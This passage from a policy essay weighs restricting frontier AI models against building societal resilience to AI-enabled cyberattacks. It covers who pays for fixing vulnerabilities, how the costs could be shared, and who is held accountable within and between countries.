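The framework measures a country's defences, while *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) helps a government choose which to build. Bernardi and colleagues trace the chain of events from an AI system to harm and look for places to break it. Some measures avoid a harmful use, some defend against it, and others remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, police could pursue people who sell stolen passwords, the hospital could install security updates, and tested backups could shorten the recovery. According to Gandhi and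 colleagues' summary, Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's second premise.

Governments could use tests of frontier models to set deadlines for resilience policies, which usually lack them. If a restricted model can build working cyberattacks in April, a government could assume that anyone will be able to download a similar model by September. It could then set a target for that date, such as having 90% of hospitals install critical fixes within two weeks, and publish the results. This would combine the two conceptions, since the government would use a scaling-based warning to plan a socio-technical response. The five-month estimate rests on a single observation, so a cautious government would plan for less time.

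### Who pays and who answers for the result

Restricting a model costs developers sales and denies access to users, including researchers and small firms that wanted the model for defence. Taxpayers and the operators of the systems under attack pay for most of the work of building resilience. In open-source software, volunteers do much of this work. Anthropic offers them free scans and six months of free access to Claude, but this does not compensate them for the hours they spend reading reports.

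If each of the 4,866 unfixed reports took ten hours to check and resolve, at $100 an hour, the work would cost about $4.9 million, which a government or a leading AI company could easily afford. But it would take one person about 27 years of full-time work, and only a few people know each program well enough to do it. Money would help most if it arrived early enough to train more people to do this work.

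Several parties could fairly share the cost of strengthening society. A developer that profits from a model with dangerous uses could contribute to a repair fund in proportion to its revenue. Companies that build products on free software could pay for its upkeep. Taxpayers would still have to pay to protect schools, water plants and small hospitals, because defending them isn't very profitable.

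Restriction makes it clear who took the decision, but no voter or regulator had authorised Anthropic's choice of which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a later example, in which the company passed some users' requests to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power. But open-weight models have their own accountability gap, because their developers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them.

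A policy of resilience can spread responsibility among so many people that no one is held to account. If criminals break into a hospital's computers through a software flaw that a volunteer has known about for 100 days, the volunteer, the software seller, the hospital and the health ministry can each blame another. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, partly addresses this by making companies that sell digital products responsible for fixing flaws in them, including flaws in open-source components. Volunteers who sell nothing are exempt. A legislature could also require the health ministry to report each year how many hospitals met their targets.

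No similar arrangement exists between countries. The governments of the United States and China are best placed to restrict frontier models, because the leading developers are there. A country with weak defences may gain far more from a delay than either of them, but it has no vote on whether to delay or for how long.
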